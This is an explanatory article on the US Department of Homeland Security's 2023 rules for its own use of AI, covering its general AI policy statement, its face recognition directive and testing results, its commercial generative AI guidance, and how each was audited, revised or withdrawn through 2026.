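# The US Department of Homeland Security's 2023 rules on its own use of AI

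## Policy Statement 139-06: general principles for acquiring and using AI

In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued three documents governing its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). Policy Statement 139-06 set general principles for acquiring and using AI. Directive 026-11 covered face recognition, and a later policy statement covered commercial generative AI tools such as chatbots. The rules applied to the department's components (its agencies and offices), including Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

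Some of the AI these components use directly affects individuals. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis from early 2025, describes a CBP system that uses passengers' travel patterns and past records to select some for extra scrutiny. ICE computes a "Hurricane Score" to estimate how likely each non-citizen it supervises outside detention is to abscond.

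Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas created an AI Task Force on 20 April 2023 to advance the department's use of AI. Its co-chairs were Eric Hysen, the chief information officer, and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology. According to the trade publication HSToday, Mayorkas promised AI "rigorously tested to avoid bias and disparate impact". Disparate impact occurs when a rule or system that appears neutral leads to a markedly worse outcome for one group.

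Section 7224(b) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, required the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue "policies and procedures" on acquiring and using AI. The policies and procedures had to give full consideration to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and to security against misuse. The act became law on 23 December 2022 and set a deadline of 180 days, or 21 June 2023. Mayorkas signed Policy Statement 139-06 on 8 August, 48 days late. DHS published it on 14 September, the day it named Hysen its first chief AI officer.

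### The principles and their qualifiers

Policy Statement 139-06 first commits DHS to acquiring and using AI only in ways consistent with the Constitution and other applicable law, and "only where AI adoption improves mission effectiveness". The second condition adds more, because DHS already had to follow the law. The statement also commits DHS to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued in December 2020. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition, Face Capture* (2023), explains that the order sets principles for federal AI outside national security and defense.

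The policy statement also says that DHS will not handle data for AI, or build AI systems that make or support decisions, based on "inappropriate consideration" of race, ethnicity, nationality, national origin, religion, age, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or medical condition.

The policy needs the word "inappropriate" because a flat ban on considering the eleven traits would stop ordinary border work. Officers must consider nationality, for example, since it determines who needs a visa. But people can disagree about which uses are inappropriate. Suppose CBP trains a model on the results of past inspections to rank arriving travelers for a second search, and the model raises the score of everyone from one country because inspectors once found more contraband among its citizens. A government lawyer could defend this as a lawful use of nationality, citing the same sentence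 of the policy that a civil rights lawyer could cite to call it profiling.

Testing matters most for models that contain none of the listed traits. The ranking model might have no field for ethnicity and still infer it from route, language or method of payment. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 travelers for a search, and one ethnic group accounts for 1,000 of the travelers and 150 of the flags. Members of that group have a 15 percent chance of being searched, against about 4 percent for everyone else. If officers find contraband in 2 percent of searches in both groups, the model treats the groups alike by hit rate, but it places a heavier burden on innocent people in the smaller group. Officers search 147 of that group's 997 innocent travelers, compared with 343 of the other 8,993. A commitment to disparate impact analysis brings this gap to light, but someone still has to choose the measure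 and decide how wide a gap is too wide.

According to Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023), DHS will not use AI to "improperly profile, target or to discriminate" against anyone on the basis of the listed traits, or "as reprisal or solely because of exercising their Constitutional rights". If the ranking model adds points for both social media posts that criticize the government and a one-way ticket, the posts are not the sole reason for the search. The ban on reprisal might still apply, but reprisal implies a motive, which an investigator would have to find in the people who chose the model's inputs. Such a case is plausible because CBP has used a commercial tool called Babel, which searches social media, to help identify travelers for additional screening, as Just Security notes.

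The limit on surveillance has the same structure. It rules out "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". A model that scores every arriving traveler is systemic and large-scale by design, so whether it is allowed depends only on whether the monitoring is "improper". Directive 026-11, released the same day, contains a nearly identical ban that is firmer because it omits that word.

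The remaining principles concern management. DHS was to develop a risk framework "to evaluate all use cases early in their life cycle", with specialists advising on "higher risk use cases, as appropriate". It also committed to protecting AI from cyberattacks and from "malicious degradation of algorithmic functions". For the ranking model, that would include a smuggler tampering with the records it learns from.

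Human oversight would mean that an officer, not the model, orders the search. This may not protect travelers much. Just Security points to the well-documented tendency of people to defer to automated outputs, and that concern clearly applies to an officer who sees a high score before meeting the traveler.

DHS's later handling of a different rule suggests how it reads words like "as appropriate". A March 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required extra safeguards for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights. DHS at first presumed that every immigration use met this standard. It then reversed this for many uses, and Just Security found that the reason often seemed to be that a person reviewed the output. One tool left outside the safeguards was a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals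 and vehicles at the border, although its purpose is to help agents find and detain people. The memorandum gave DHS discretion similar to that in Policy Statement 139-06, and DHS used it to narrow its own duties.

A footnote in the statement covers what lawyers call domain law, the law that already governs an activity whatever tools an agency uses. For the ranking model, this is the customs and immigration law on border searches. The AI policy adds to that law without replacing any of it. The footnote also covers the duty to disclose evidence favorable to a defendant, which the Supreme Court grounded in due process in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). If a search led to a prosecution, and the government held records showing that the model often erred in similar cases, prosecutors might have to disclose them. An agency that keeps no such records, or does not know that a vendor keeps them, would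 struggle to comply.

### Who was to fill in the details

The statement left much to judgment, so it mattered who sat on the AI Policy Working Group it created. The group had six members: Hysen, Kusnezov, the chief procurement officer Paul Courtney, the chief privacy officer Mason Clutter, the civil rights officer Shoba Sivaprasad Wadhia, and the under secretary for policy Robert Silvers. Section 7224(b) had required the holders of four of these posts to take part in the rulemaking, and DHS added the science and policy posts. The group would recommend a lasting framework to Mayorkas, and components would consult the group on reducing risks.

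Clutter's Privacy Office reviews DHS programs for compliance with privacy law and policy. Wadhia's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL) advises on civil rights and investigates complaints. Their seats gave them a say in developing the rules, though their offices' record gave some reason to doubt their influence. In *AI Insight Forum*, a December 2023 statement to senators, Patel (2023) of the Brennan Center for Justice wrote that the department's civil rights, legal and privacy staff "have traditionally been easily overruled based on operational concerns". Patel was discussing data tools at the department's intelligence office, and added that these staff lacked the means to evaluate AI rigorously.

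Policy Statement 139-06 gave components two weeks to name representatives and supply inventories of their AI. A formal directive, with an instruction setting out procedures, was due within 12 months, by August 2024. In the act, Congress had called for both policies and procedures by June 2023, but the statement supplied mostly principles, with new procedures to follow once the directive existed.

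Reactions in September 2023 were mixed. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, praised Mayorkas and saw the policies as a way to steer private developers through government purchasing. Perkins Coie likewise told clients that the rules could bring new testing requirements for companies selling AI to DHS. Biometric Update's *AI is everywhere can DHS trust what its telling them* was more skeptical, observing that both new policies "promise good behavior" and that the missions DHS listed lent themselves to tracking and control. *Mayorkas Issues ‘Pinky Promise’ to Not Weaponize AI Against Americans*, a hostile article on the partisan right-wing site NewsBusters, contrasted the promises with a DHS grant program that it accused of targeting conservatives.

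A few months later, the Latino civil rights organization UnidosUS (2024) cited the statement in comments on law enforcement technology, describing it as a commitment to constitutional principles that agencies should revisit and update. It asked DHS and the Justice Department to refuse "use exemptions that undermine civil rights and liberties" and to give affected communities a formal role. Most critics doubted that DHS would keep its commitments because the statement had no means of enforcement.

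### The directive of January 2025

Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed the formal directive in January 2025, about five months late and in the last days of the Biden administration. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, it superseded Policy Statement 139-06, issued in August 2023. The statement had therefore been in force for about 17 months.

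The directive turned several principles into a list of prohibited uses. The clearest addition to the list bars DHS personnel from using AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions, or for denying government benefits. Another new entry forbids sharing DHS data or AI outputs with third parties for uses that break the law or government policy. The directive also set requirements for buying, testing and operating AI and for reporting incidents, which brought it much closer to the "procedures" Congress had asked for.

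The old qualifiers remained in slightly different words. "Inappropriate consideration" became "unlawful or improper consideration", and the ban on mass surveillance now covered monitoring that was "unlawful or improper". The list of protected traits grew to include emotional state and, more surprisingly, "future behavior predictions". A model that ranks travelers by the chance that they carry contraband predicts behavior, and so does the Hurricane Score. Unless DHS meant to shut down both kinds of system, which nothing suggests, the word "improper" again had to separate permitted predictions from forbidden ones.

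The directive had a broader scope than the act. Section 7228 exempts the intelligence community, which includes the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, but CDO Magazine reported that the directive covered intelligence elements and national security systems. Patel had complained about this kind of exemption in federal AI rules.

### The inventory and the audits

DHS can enforce a prohibition only if it knows which AI systems exist. The AI use case inventory, a public list that Executive Order 13960 and section 7225 of the act require from federal agencies, is meant to provide that information. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked the two cybersecurity entries on the DHS list and found that one of them was not AI. GAO said the mislabeled entry, a tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback, "raises questions about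 the overall reliability" of the inventory, as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). Two entries are a tiny sample, and wrongly including a tool does less harm than leaving one out, but the finding exposed a weakness in the process, since DHS had not been verifying what its components submitted. GAO made eight recommendations, the first of which was to check submissions for accuracy, and DHS agreed to all of them.

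The department's own Inspector General reached a similar conclusion a year later. The audit, released on 30 January 2025, examined how far DHS had developed and implemented AI policies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The auditors credited DHS with issuing guidance, appointing a chief AI officer and setting up the task force and working groups, but found that it had not fully carried out its AI strategy because it lacked a complete plan for doing so. Seldon, in *OIG*, a summary for HSToday, reports that a lack of resources had also held back governance, and that neither headquarters nor the components had a formal process for verifying AI data. The shortage is notable because section 7224(b) had required the privacy and civil rights officers to tell Congress what extra staff and money the work would need. The Inspector General made 20 recommendations,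 and DHS agreed with all of them.

By then the inventory had grown from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active uses in the list published in December 2024. Just Security considered it better than other agencies' lists, but found the same stock paragraph under every CBP system that affected rights or safety and had no compliance extension. In that paragraph, CBP says that it has identified and mitigated the risks and that the details may be sensitive. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 23 percent of the listed uses involved personal information. For another 63 percent, mostly new or retired projects, the inventory did not indicate whether they did.

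The review of the Hurricane Score is one good example of the system working. According to Just Security, Hysen's team concluded that the algorithm "was not being sufficiently tested for bias in the output". The team ran further tests and found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. This is what the 2023 principles had called for, but the review left the score's other listed risks, such as unrepresentative training data, largely unexplained.

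### The rules in late 2026

Policy Statement 139-06 is no longer in force. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's AI order on returning to office in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced its March 2024 memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which keeps the annual inventory and requires minimum safeguards for AI that it classes as high-impact. Agencies across the government now work under M-25-21. For example, CSOSA's *PS 2040 Artificial Intelligence AI* (2025), the AI policy of a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, lists it among its authorities. Section 7224(b) still applies because Congress gave that subsection no expiry date.

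CRCL, one of the offices meant to apply the rules, has shrunk. In June 2025 DHS asked GAO to close a recommendation on surveillance technology because DHS had sent layoff notices to CRCL's staff. GAO refused, pointing out that a statute provides for the civil rights officer's post.

DHS's use of AI has kept growing. The January 2026 inventory lists more than 200 uses, and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE had nearly doubled its number of uses since July 2025. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

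DHS updated its directive in October 2026. The new version allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the bans on prohibited uses, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Outside experts quickly objected. Under the 2023 statement, an official who wanted to run a doubtful system had to argue that it was not "improper", but the chief AI officer can now concede that it is and waive the ban. Patel had warned in 2023 about a narrower waiver power in OMB's draft memorandum, partly because agencies would not have to report waivers publicly.

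The inventory is still the public's main way to learn which AI systems DHS uses, but it has not kept up with them. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's own minimal transparency standards.

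## Directive 026-11: rules and tests for face recognition

Directive 026-11, dated 11 September 2023, went further than Policy Statement 139-06 by banning certain uses of face recognition, naming the officials who had to approve other uses, and requiring regular tests. The directive mattered more because no federal law expressly authorizes or limits the government's use of the technology, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). By then CBP was using face recognition on arrivals at all international airports and on departures at 53 airports.

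### Four kinds of face technology

The directive defines four terms, including verification and identification, which Perkins Coie quotes in its summary. Verification means "confirming an identity claim" by comparing one face with one claimed identity. A TSA checkpoint unit does this when it photographs a traveler and compares the picture with the photo on the traveler's ID. Identification means searching a database of known faces, which can return one person or a list of candidates. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE, uses the commercial search tool Clearview AI to identify people in images of child abuse.

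Face capture means detecting a face in an image or video and extracting it. It includes checking that a live person is in front of the camera rather than, for example, a printed photograph. An airport camera captures a traveler's face when it finds the face in the frame and crops the picture, even if no other program then compares the face with anything. Face analysis means using an algorithm to estimate a person's characteristics from an image, such as whether the person is under 18.

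Identification is riskier than verification because it involves many more comparisons. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. At a checkpoint, a random impostor with a stolen ID would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A search of 10 million photos with the same algorithm would return about ten wrong candidates on average, even if the person sought were not in the database. An agency can require a closer resemblance for a match, but the system will then miss more true matches. The wrong candidates would also be spread unevenly across groups. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that even the best algorithms are likely to produce false matches for some groups, specifically Black people, people of East Asian descent, women and older adults.

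### What the directive forbade

The directive bars DHS from using face recognition or face capture to enable "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking". DHS kept CBP's airport cameras running and later published test results for them, so it clearly did not think the ban covered them, although a literal reading could. One defensible reading is that surveillance includes using street cameras to follow a traveler around a city, but not confirming the traveler's identity once at a border post where an officer would check a passport anyway.

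The same sentence protects people who exercise their constitutional rights, but sources differ on whether it includes the word "solely". In September 2023, HSToday and Perkins Coie both quoted a ban on targeting anyone "solely for exercising their Constitutional rights". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025) quotes the sentence without the word. The earlier wording is probably right, because two publications quoted it within weeks of the directive's release.

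The word "solely" would let agents cite a second purpose, as it would in the similar ban in Policy Statement 139-06. If agents searched immigration records for demonstrators' faces, they could say they were looking for people with deportation orders. Without the word, the demonstrators' lawyers could argue that agents must not consider protest attendance at all when choosing whom to search.

The directive also uses "solely" in its clause on race and similar traits. DHS committed not to collect, use, share or keep face data "solely based on" any of ten traits, which leaves room to use race alongside another factor. The list omits nationality, although Policy Statement 139-06 includes it. DHS may have left it out because its rules on opting out and on keeping photos depend on citizenship.

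When face recognition is used to identify someone, the directive forbids using a match as "the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". Deportation is mostly a civil matter, so the rule covers immigration arrests as well as criminal ones. But it does not specify how much more evidence an agent needs, so an agent might claim to comply just by comparing the two photos and concluding that they match.

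The algorithm's answer can weaken this human check. In a 2020 study, researchers at DHS's own test facility found that it influenced people's judgments of whether two faces matched. DHS acknowledged to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that a match can bias the reviewer, making a false match harder to catch. HSI has stricter procedures for child abuse cases, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. Its investigators must exhaust other techniques before using face recognition and must corroborate any lead with additional evidence.

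US citizens have a right to opt out, but only of certain uses outside law enforcement. Jason Lim, who manages identity technology at TSA, told the Commission in March 2024 that travelers who refuse a photo keep their place in line, and that officers turn off the camera. He said that signs and the screen tell travelers they can decline. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, had collected preliminary reports that suggested otherwise. More than 85 percent of its respondents said that clear signs were lacking, and more than 95 percent said that officers had not asked whether they wanted to take part. People with complaints may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the figures for all travelers could be lower.

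Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS told the Commission that most people at an official checkpoint that can disrupt their trip "would simply defer". Better signs would not solve this problem. At CBP's entry checks, 247,338 people opted out between January 2018 and February 2024, or about one in every 2,000 encounters. The rate among citizens was presumably higher, since the encounters seem to include foreigners with no right to opt out. Even so, the rate is low enough to fit MacCleery's explanation, though it could also be low because most people do not mind face recognition.

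The ban on face analysis is the clearest of the rules. It prohibits software that claims to read nervousness or ethnic origin from a face, whether or not the use would be judged "improper". The only exception is estimating age, and DHS oversight bodies must specifically approve each such use.

The directive also limits the sharing of face data that DHS holds and requires protection against cyberattacks. Deleting photos quickly helps with both because it leaves fewer photos to share or steal. Biometric Update reports that DHS deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours of capture but often keeps those of noncitizens for up to 14 days.

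### Approving a new use

Peter Mina of CRCL told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that four headquarters offices had to review each new use before a component could start it. They were Hysen's office, the Science and Technology Directorate, CRCL and the Privacy Office. Hysen, as chief information officer, then approved the use in coordination with the head of the component. He also oversaw how DHS acquired and rolled out the technology, so he had a stake in the success of the systems he approved.

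In urgent cases, a component head could ask the chief information officer for a provisional 30-day approval in writing, with notice to the policy under secretary, the Chief Privacy Officer and CRCL. The use still had to comply with the directive, but HSToday quotes only a requirement that the component "initiates compliance actions within 30-days", so the component could wait until day 29 to begin its paperwork. The privacy and civil rights offices would normally review a system before its first use, but they might learn of an urgent one only as it started.

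The directive applied to systems operated by DHS or on its behalf, except in research and development. Officers sometimes also searched other agencies' systems. For example, fraud investigators at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, a DHS component, could use face recognition in a database of consular records. In June 2024 DHS told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that the fraud unit did not track its use of other agencies' systems and could not provide figures on false matches.

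DHS also had to review its existing uses of face recognition, and it told the Commission that it had done so. The directive required a separate privacy compliance review of TSA's program, but that review had not taken place by May 2025, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025).

### How DHS tests face recognition

The directive required DHS to test every use for unintended bias and disparate impact at least once every three years. The Science and Technology Directorate was to set the accuracy measures and procedures, following international standards and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

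NIST tests the algorithm alone, in a laboratory. The results are useful for comparing products, but they cannot show how a system will perform with a particular camera and a line of hurried travelers. A scenario test comes closer, because volunteers use the whole system at a mock checkpoint. An operational test takes place in a working airport, with real conditions and a larger sample, but testers have less reliable information about each traveler's identity and demographic group.

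DHS runs its scenario tests at the Maryland Test Facility, a 24,000-square-foot laboratory that opened in 2014. Volunteers report their own race and gender, and staff measure their skin tone with a colorimeter. By November 2023 the facility had worked with 3,657 volunteers, born in 102 countries. Its researchers told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that most errors in their tests came from the cameras, not the algorithms. They showed visitors twelve photos of one volunteer, taken by different cameras on the same day in the same light, in which the volunteer's skin tone varied widely.

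### The results of January 2025

DHS published its first report under the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. DHS had identified 14 uses of face recognition or face capture and reviewed eight of them. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition* lists the eight as five CBP systems for travelers entering or leaving the country, two TSA checkpoint systems, and one used in HSI's work on child abuse. None was for finding people to deport. The reviewers used direct tests, statistics from daily operations, and results from outside testers.

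In a scenario test with more than 1,600 volunteers, the main TSA system, which compares travelers with their own IDs, captured a usable image more than 99 percent of the time and matched more than 99 percent of faces correctly. Black volunteers had the lowest matching rate of any group, at 98 percent, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The trade publication MeriTalk gives a rate above 99 percent for white volunteers. At these rates, officers would need to resolve failed matches for about 20 in every 1,000 Black travelers and fewer than 10 in every 1,000 white travelers.

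TSA had a larger problem with its one-to-many system, the PreCheck Touchless Identity Solution, which searches for a traveler's face among many stored photos. The system is a prototype for travelers enrolled in TSA's expedited screening program. It captured faces successfully only 93 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 88 to 97 percent across demographic groups, and MeriTalk reports that it was lower for volunteers with darker skin tones.

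The fault was in the software that checks whether a photo contains a face before the system tries to match it. For some volunteers, this software failed to detect a face. Nextgov reports that the matching algorithm itself was more than 99 percent accurate. If 930 of 1,000 travelers got past the first step, 70 would have failed there and fewer than 10 would then fail to match. A test of the matching algorithm alone would therefore have missed most of the failures.

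TSA responded by adding a manual photo step, which takes two or three seconds. It also began evaluating new detection algorithms, which it planned to introduce later in 2025. The manual step removes most of the inconvenience, but darker-skinned travelers would still need it more often until TSA replaced the software.

DHS's main finding was that the technology worked more than 99 percent of the time on average for "systems that are fully operational". That average excluded the PreCheck system, which had the worst result, because it was still a prototype.

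CBP's systems showed smaller gaps. MeriTalk reports that matching succeeded for 98 percent of people with darker skin and more than 99 percent of those with lighter skin. At one set of CBP portals, the rate was 97 percent for people aged 18 to 30 and above 99 percent for other ages. DHS warned that its tests could reliably detect only differences of 5 percent or more, so it could not tell whether these gaps were real. A gap of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more failures per million travelers, which could matter at CBP's scale.

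These percentages measure how often a system recognized people it should have recognized. We can infer little from them about how often a search of a large database would point to the wrong person, the error that could lead to a wrongful arrest.

### Reception in 2023 and 2024

Civil rights groups worried most about identification. In January 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that ICE policy allowed searches "in furtherance of ongoing investigations", which could include searches for people not suspected of a crime or an immigration violation. A 2022 study by Georgetown Law's privacy center found that ICE had used face recognition to search the driver's license photos of about a third of American adults.

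DHS replied to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that ICE's deportation branch "prioritizes dangerous noncitizens who undermine public safety" rather than focusing on random people. This answers a complaint about whom ICE looks for, but the Georgetown researchers were also concerned about whose photos it searches. A search for one dangerous person can include the photos of millions of others.

DHS's answer on skin tone had a similar gap. In 2023, nonprofits helping Black asylum seekers said that CBP One, the phone app for booking asylum appointments, could not map the features of people with darker skin, so they could not upload a photo and register. CBP later cited a match rate of 99.5 percent for people from African countries. But the nonprofits had complained about face capture, and a match rate normally leaves out anyone whose photo the system never accepted.

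GAO found that seven federal law enforcement agencies had used face recognition without first requiring staff training, according to Government Executive's *Civil Rights commission digs into government use of facial recognition* (2024). DHS accepted GAO's recommendations, and CBP said it expected to introduce a basic course in April 2024, but GAO still listed its recommendation to CBP as open that June. CBP officials told the Civil Rights Commission that face recognition had caught more than 1,900 impostors trying to enter the country.

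The law firm Perkins Coie expected the rules to influence private companies' own biometric policies and advised those companies to consult specialist lawyers. Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the supplier Clearview AI, told the Commission that his company had required training for all users since early 2020. He also cited its high scores in NIST's tests. The Commission cautioned in its report that those tests are voluntary and cannot predict how an algorithm will perform in the field.

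Concern in Congress was mainly about TSA. In November 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked the department's Inspector General to examine TSA's authority to use face recognition and its handling of travelers' data.

The Commission called the Maryland Test Facility a promising model and found no other agency that tested whole systems in this way. But it wanted agencies to audit their use of face recognition, and it asked Congress to give people harmed by misuse a legal remedy. Its chair, Rochelle Garza, argued that an agency should fix any disparity promptly or suspend the system until it had. The directive required DHS to look for such disparities and try to reduce them. TSA kept its PreCheck system running with the manual step while it looked for better software.

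## The policy on commercial generative AI tools, and its withdrawal

The third document, Policy Statement 139-07, governed commercial generative AI tools that any employee could open in a web browser. These tools produce new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a typed request, or prompt. Hysen, the chief information officer, signed the policy on 24 October 2023, and DHS posted it online in November. In an interview for FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, he presented it as the next step after the face recognition directive in a plan to write separate rules for each type of AI.

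The two earlier documents mainly set limits. Hysen wrote this one to get people started with commercial generative AI products, and it committed DHS to "enable and encourage" their responsible use. He told FedScoop that Mayorkas had tried ChatGPT in his personal life soon after its release and had asked how the department could benefit. Mayorkas hoped officers would spend less time on routine paperwork.

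Hysen also said DHS had drawn on President Biden's AI order and on OMB's draft guidance to agencies. The order came out on 30 October, six days after the date on his memo. He explained that DHS had worked closely with the White House and had anticipated some of the requirements.

### What staff could and could not do

The policy covered commercial tools that DHS had not bought for a particular mission. According to FedScoop, Hysen stressed that it applied only to public tools and was separate from any plans to build generative AI into the department's own IT systems. It therefore covered an employee's use of ChatGPT in a browser, but not a document translation system that US Citizenship and Immigration Services was developing.

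DHS conditionally approved tools including the chatbots ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and the image generator DALL-E 2. Staff could use them "on open-source information only", meaning publicly available information. The limit matters because a prompt goes to a company's servers, where DHS has little control over who keeps the text or what they do with it.

Employees also needed a supervisor's approval and had to complete training on the responsible use of AI, along with the department's annual privacy and cybersecurity courses, according to MeriTalk. They had to sign rules of behavior as well.

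Hysen suggested that staff could immediately start using the tools to generate first drafts for a person to review, research and summarize public information, and prepare for meetings and events. He said he had found them valuable for these tasks himself. The main prohibition was on entering nonpublic information, and he reminded staff to protect department data and personal information.

Suppose an asylum officer has taken the training, signed the rules and obtained her supervisor's approval. She can paste a published GAO report into ChatGPT for a summary, check the summary against the original and use it in a briefing. She may not paste in an asylum seeker's case file, because the file is not public. Deleting the asylum seeker's name would not help, since the rest of the file would still be non-public.

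Other cases are less obvious. If an investigator asks a chatbot for public information about a company that DHS is quietly investigating, the question itself reveals the department's interest. The encouraged uses could also bring staff close to the limit, because someone preparing for a meeting usually wants to include the internal agenda, and a useful first draft often depends on facts that only the department has.

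### The privacy impact assessment

DHS published a privacy impact assessment for these tools (DHS/ALL/PIA-097), dated 19 November 2023. In it, Chief Technology Officer Dave Larrimore set out more than a dozen privacy risks and the department's response to each. Hysen and Chief Privacy Officer Clutter signed the assessment. In the abstract, DHS (2023) listed CRCL, the Privacy Office, the Science and Technology Directorate and the department's lawyers as partners in the work.

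The assessment describes a four-step process for approving each tool. DHS would look at the tool's potential uses, its security and terms of service, and any legal, privacy or civil rights issues. The terms of service matter because they determine, for example, whether a company may train future models on what users type.

The most obvious risk was that staff would enter personal data into a prompt. DHS relied on privacy training and on restricting staff to public information to prevent this. The main safeguard against inaccurate output was the human review that Hysen expected for any draft.

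Personal data could also appear in the output. An employee might ask an innocent question about a local official and receive a home address, which might be wrong. If the employee copied the address into a DHS record, the department would hold personal data that nobody had checked. DHS considered that training and rules of behavior written for generative AI only "partially mitigated" this risk.

Another risk was that staff would not get enough training on each tool. DHS marked this risk as mitigated because staff had to complete an annual course on generative AI before using any of the tools. But the course was general, and DHS said only that it "may" add training for specific tools. Tool-specific training matters when one product keeps a user's prompts and another deletes them.

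Most of these safeguards worked only if employees followed them. An officer in a hurry, or one who misunderstood what counted as public, could still paste a case file into a tool. DHS promised to monitor how staff used the tools and to look for biased or privacy-sensitive output, and the Privacy Office was to decide whether the tools needed further rules. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the Inspector General later found the oversight insufficient and some privacy compliance reviews unfinished.

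### From public chatbots to DHSChat

Michael Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, wrote in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024) that thousands of employees had taken the training and were using the commercial tools by December 2024. DHS also held weekly hands-on sessions. HSToday reported that teams simplifying messages about grant programs worked 25 to 50 percent more efficiently with the tools. Other staff used them to explain cybersecurity terms to non-experts, outline legal training for attorneys and make study aids.

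These tasks suit a public chatbot because they need little or no confidential material. Much of the paperwork that Mayorkas wanted to reduce concerns particular travelers, applicants or suspects, and the policy barred employees from using public chatbots for that work.

DHS had been looking for a way around this problem since 2023, when Hysen told FedScoop that it was experimenting with its own language models. He wanted to try both proprietary and open-source models, some in the cloud and some on the department's own hardware. On 17 December 2024 DHS announced DHSChat, an internal chatbot for all its roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and selected users in ten operating agencies. It used the same underlying technology as the commercial products, but in a closed environment where staff could enter non-public data.

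Boyce wanted DHSChat to summarize complex documents, write code and help with repetitive work such as data entry. He hoped staff could eventually use it to search DHS policies and other internal information. Government Executive (2024) reported that privacy and civil rights experts had helped develop it. Mayorkas, who had about a month left in office, called safeguards "key to the success of generative AI writ large" in Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024).

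DHS's use of generative AI was growing in its other systems too. GAO counted five generative AI uses in the department's 2023 inventory and 36 a year later. One was a coding assistant for software developers at CBP.

DHS protected its data by restricting what staff could type into the commercial tools, whereas with DHSChat it relied on controlling where the data went. MyCG's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, a Coast Guard handout, lists personal information and law enforcement sensitive material among the data that users may enter into DHSChat. The asylum officer could probably use DHSChat to summarize her case file if the file had no special restrictions.

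The internal tool greatly reduces the risk of sending the file to an outside company, but it creates other risks. DHSChat users can save their chat history and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues, some of whom might have no reason to see the man's file. Errors also matter more than they would in a summary of a GAO report, because a bad summary of a case file could affect whether a person gets asylum.

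Omissions are harder for a human reviewer to catch in such a case than false statements. The officer can check every statement in a one-page summary against the file. But if the chatbot left out the one medical report that supported the man's account, she would have to read all 60 pages to notice, and the summary would then have saved her little time.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

In a May 2025 memo, chief information officer Antoine McCord cut off access to the commercial tools and removed the earlier guidance as outdated, ending Policy Statement 139-07 after about 19 months.

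The guidance was out of date. Microsoft had already renamed Bing Chat, and Anthropic had replaced Claude 2 with newer models. DHS was one of six agencies that reported difficulty keeping their acceptable-use policies current, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The list needed updating, but its age does not by itself explain why DHS would stop staff from using any commercial chatbot with public documents.

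Reuters reported a different reason in an article that InnovationAus also published as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. Two unnamed sources said that DHS abruptly cut off access after it suspected workers of improperly using the tools with sensitive data. DHS did not respond to Reuters' questions. If the sources were right, the rules failed where they were weakest, in relying on staff to comply. The two explanations could both be true, but the Reuters account better fits a sudden and complete ban.

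Reuters was mainly investigating whether Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, had promoted his company's chatbot Grok inside the government. It could not determine whether the ban had prevented DOGE from doing so at DHS.

The ban reached the Coast Guard, a military service within DHS, in June. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) reports that members had to immediately stop using commercial tools for work and cancel any subscriptions. They could instead use three government chatbots, DHSChat, the Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT. DHSChat had just become available to the whole service, and DHS offered optional training that week. It was the only one for which the Coast Guard's handout listed personal information and law enforcement sensitive material as allowed.

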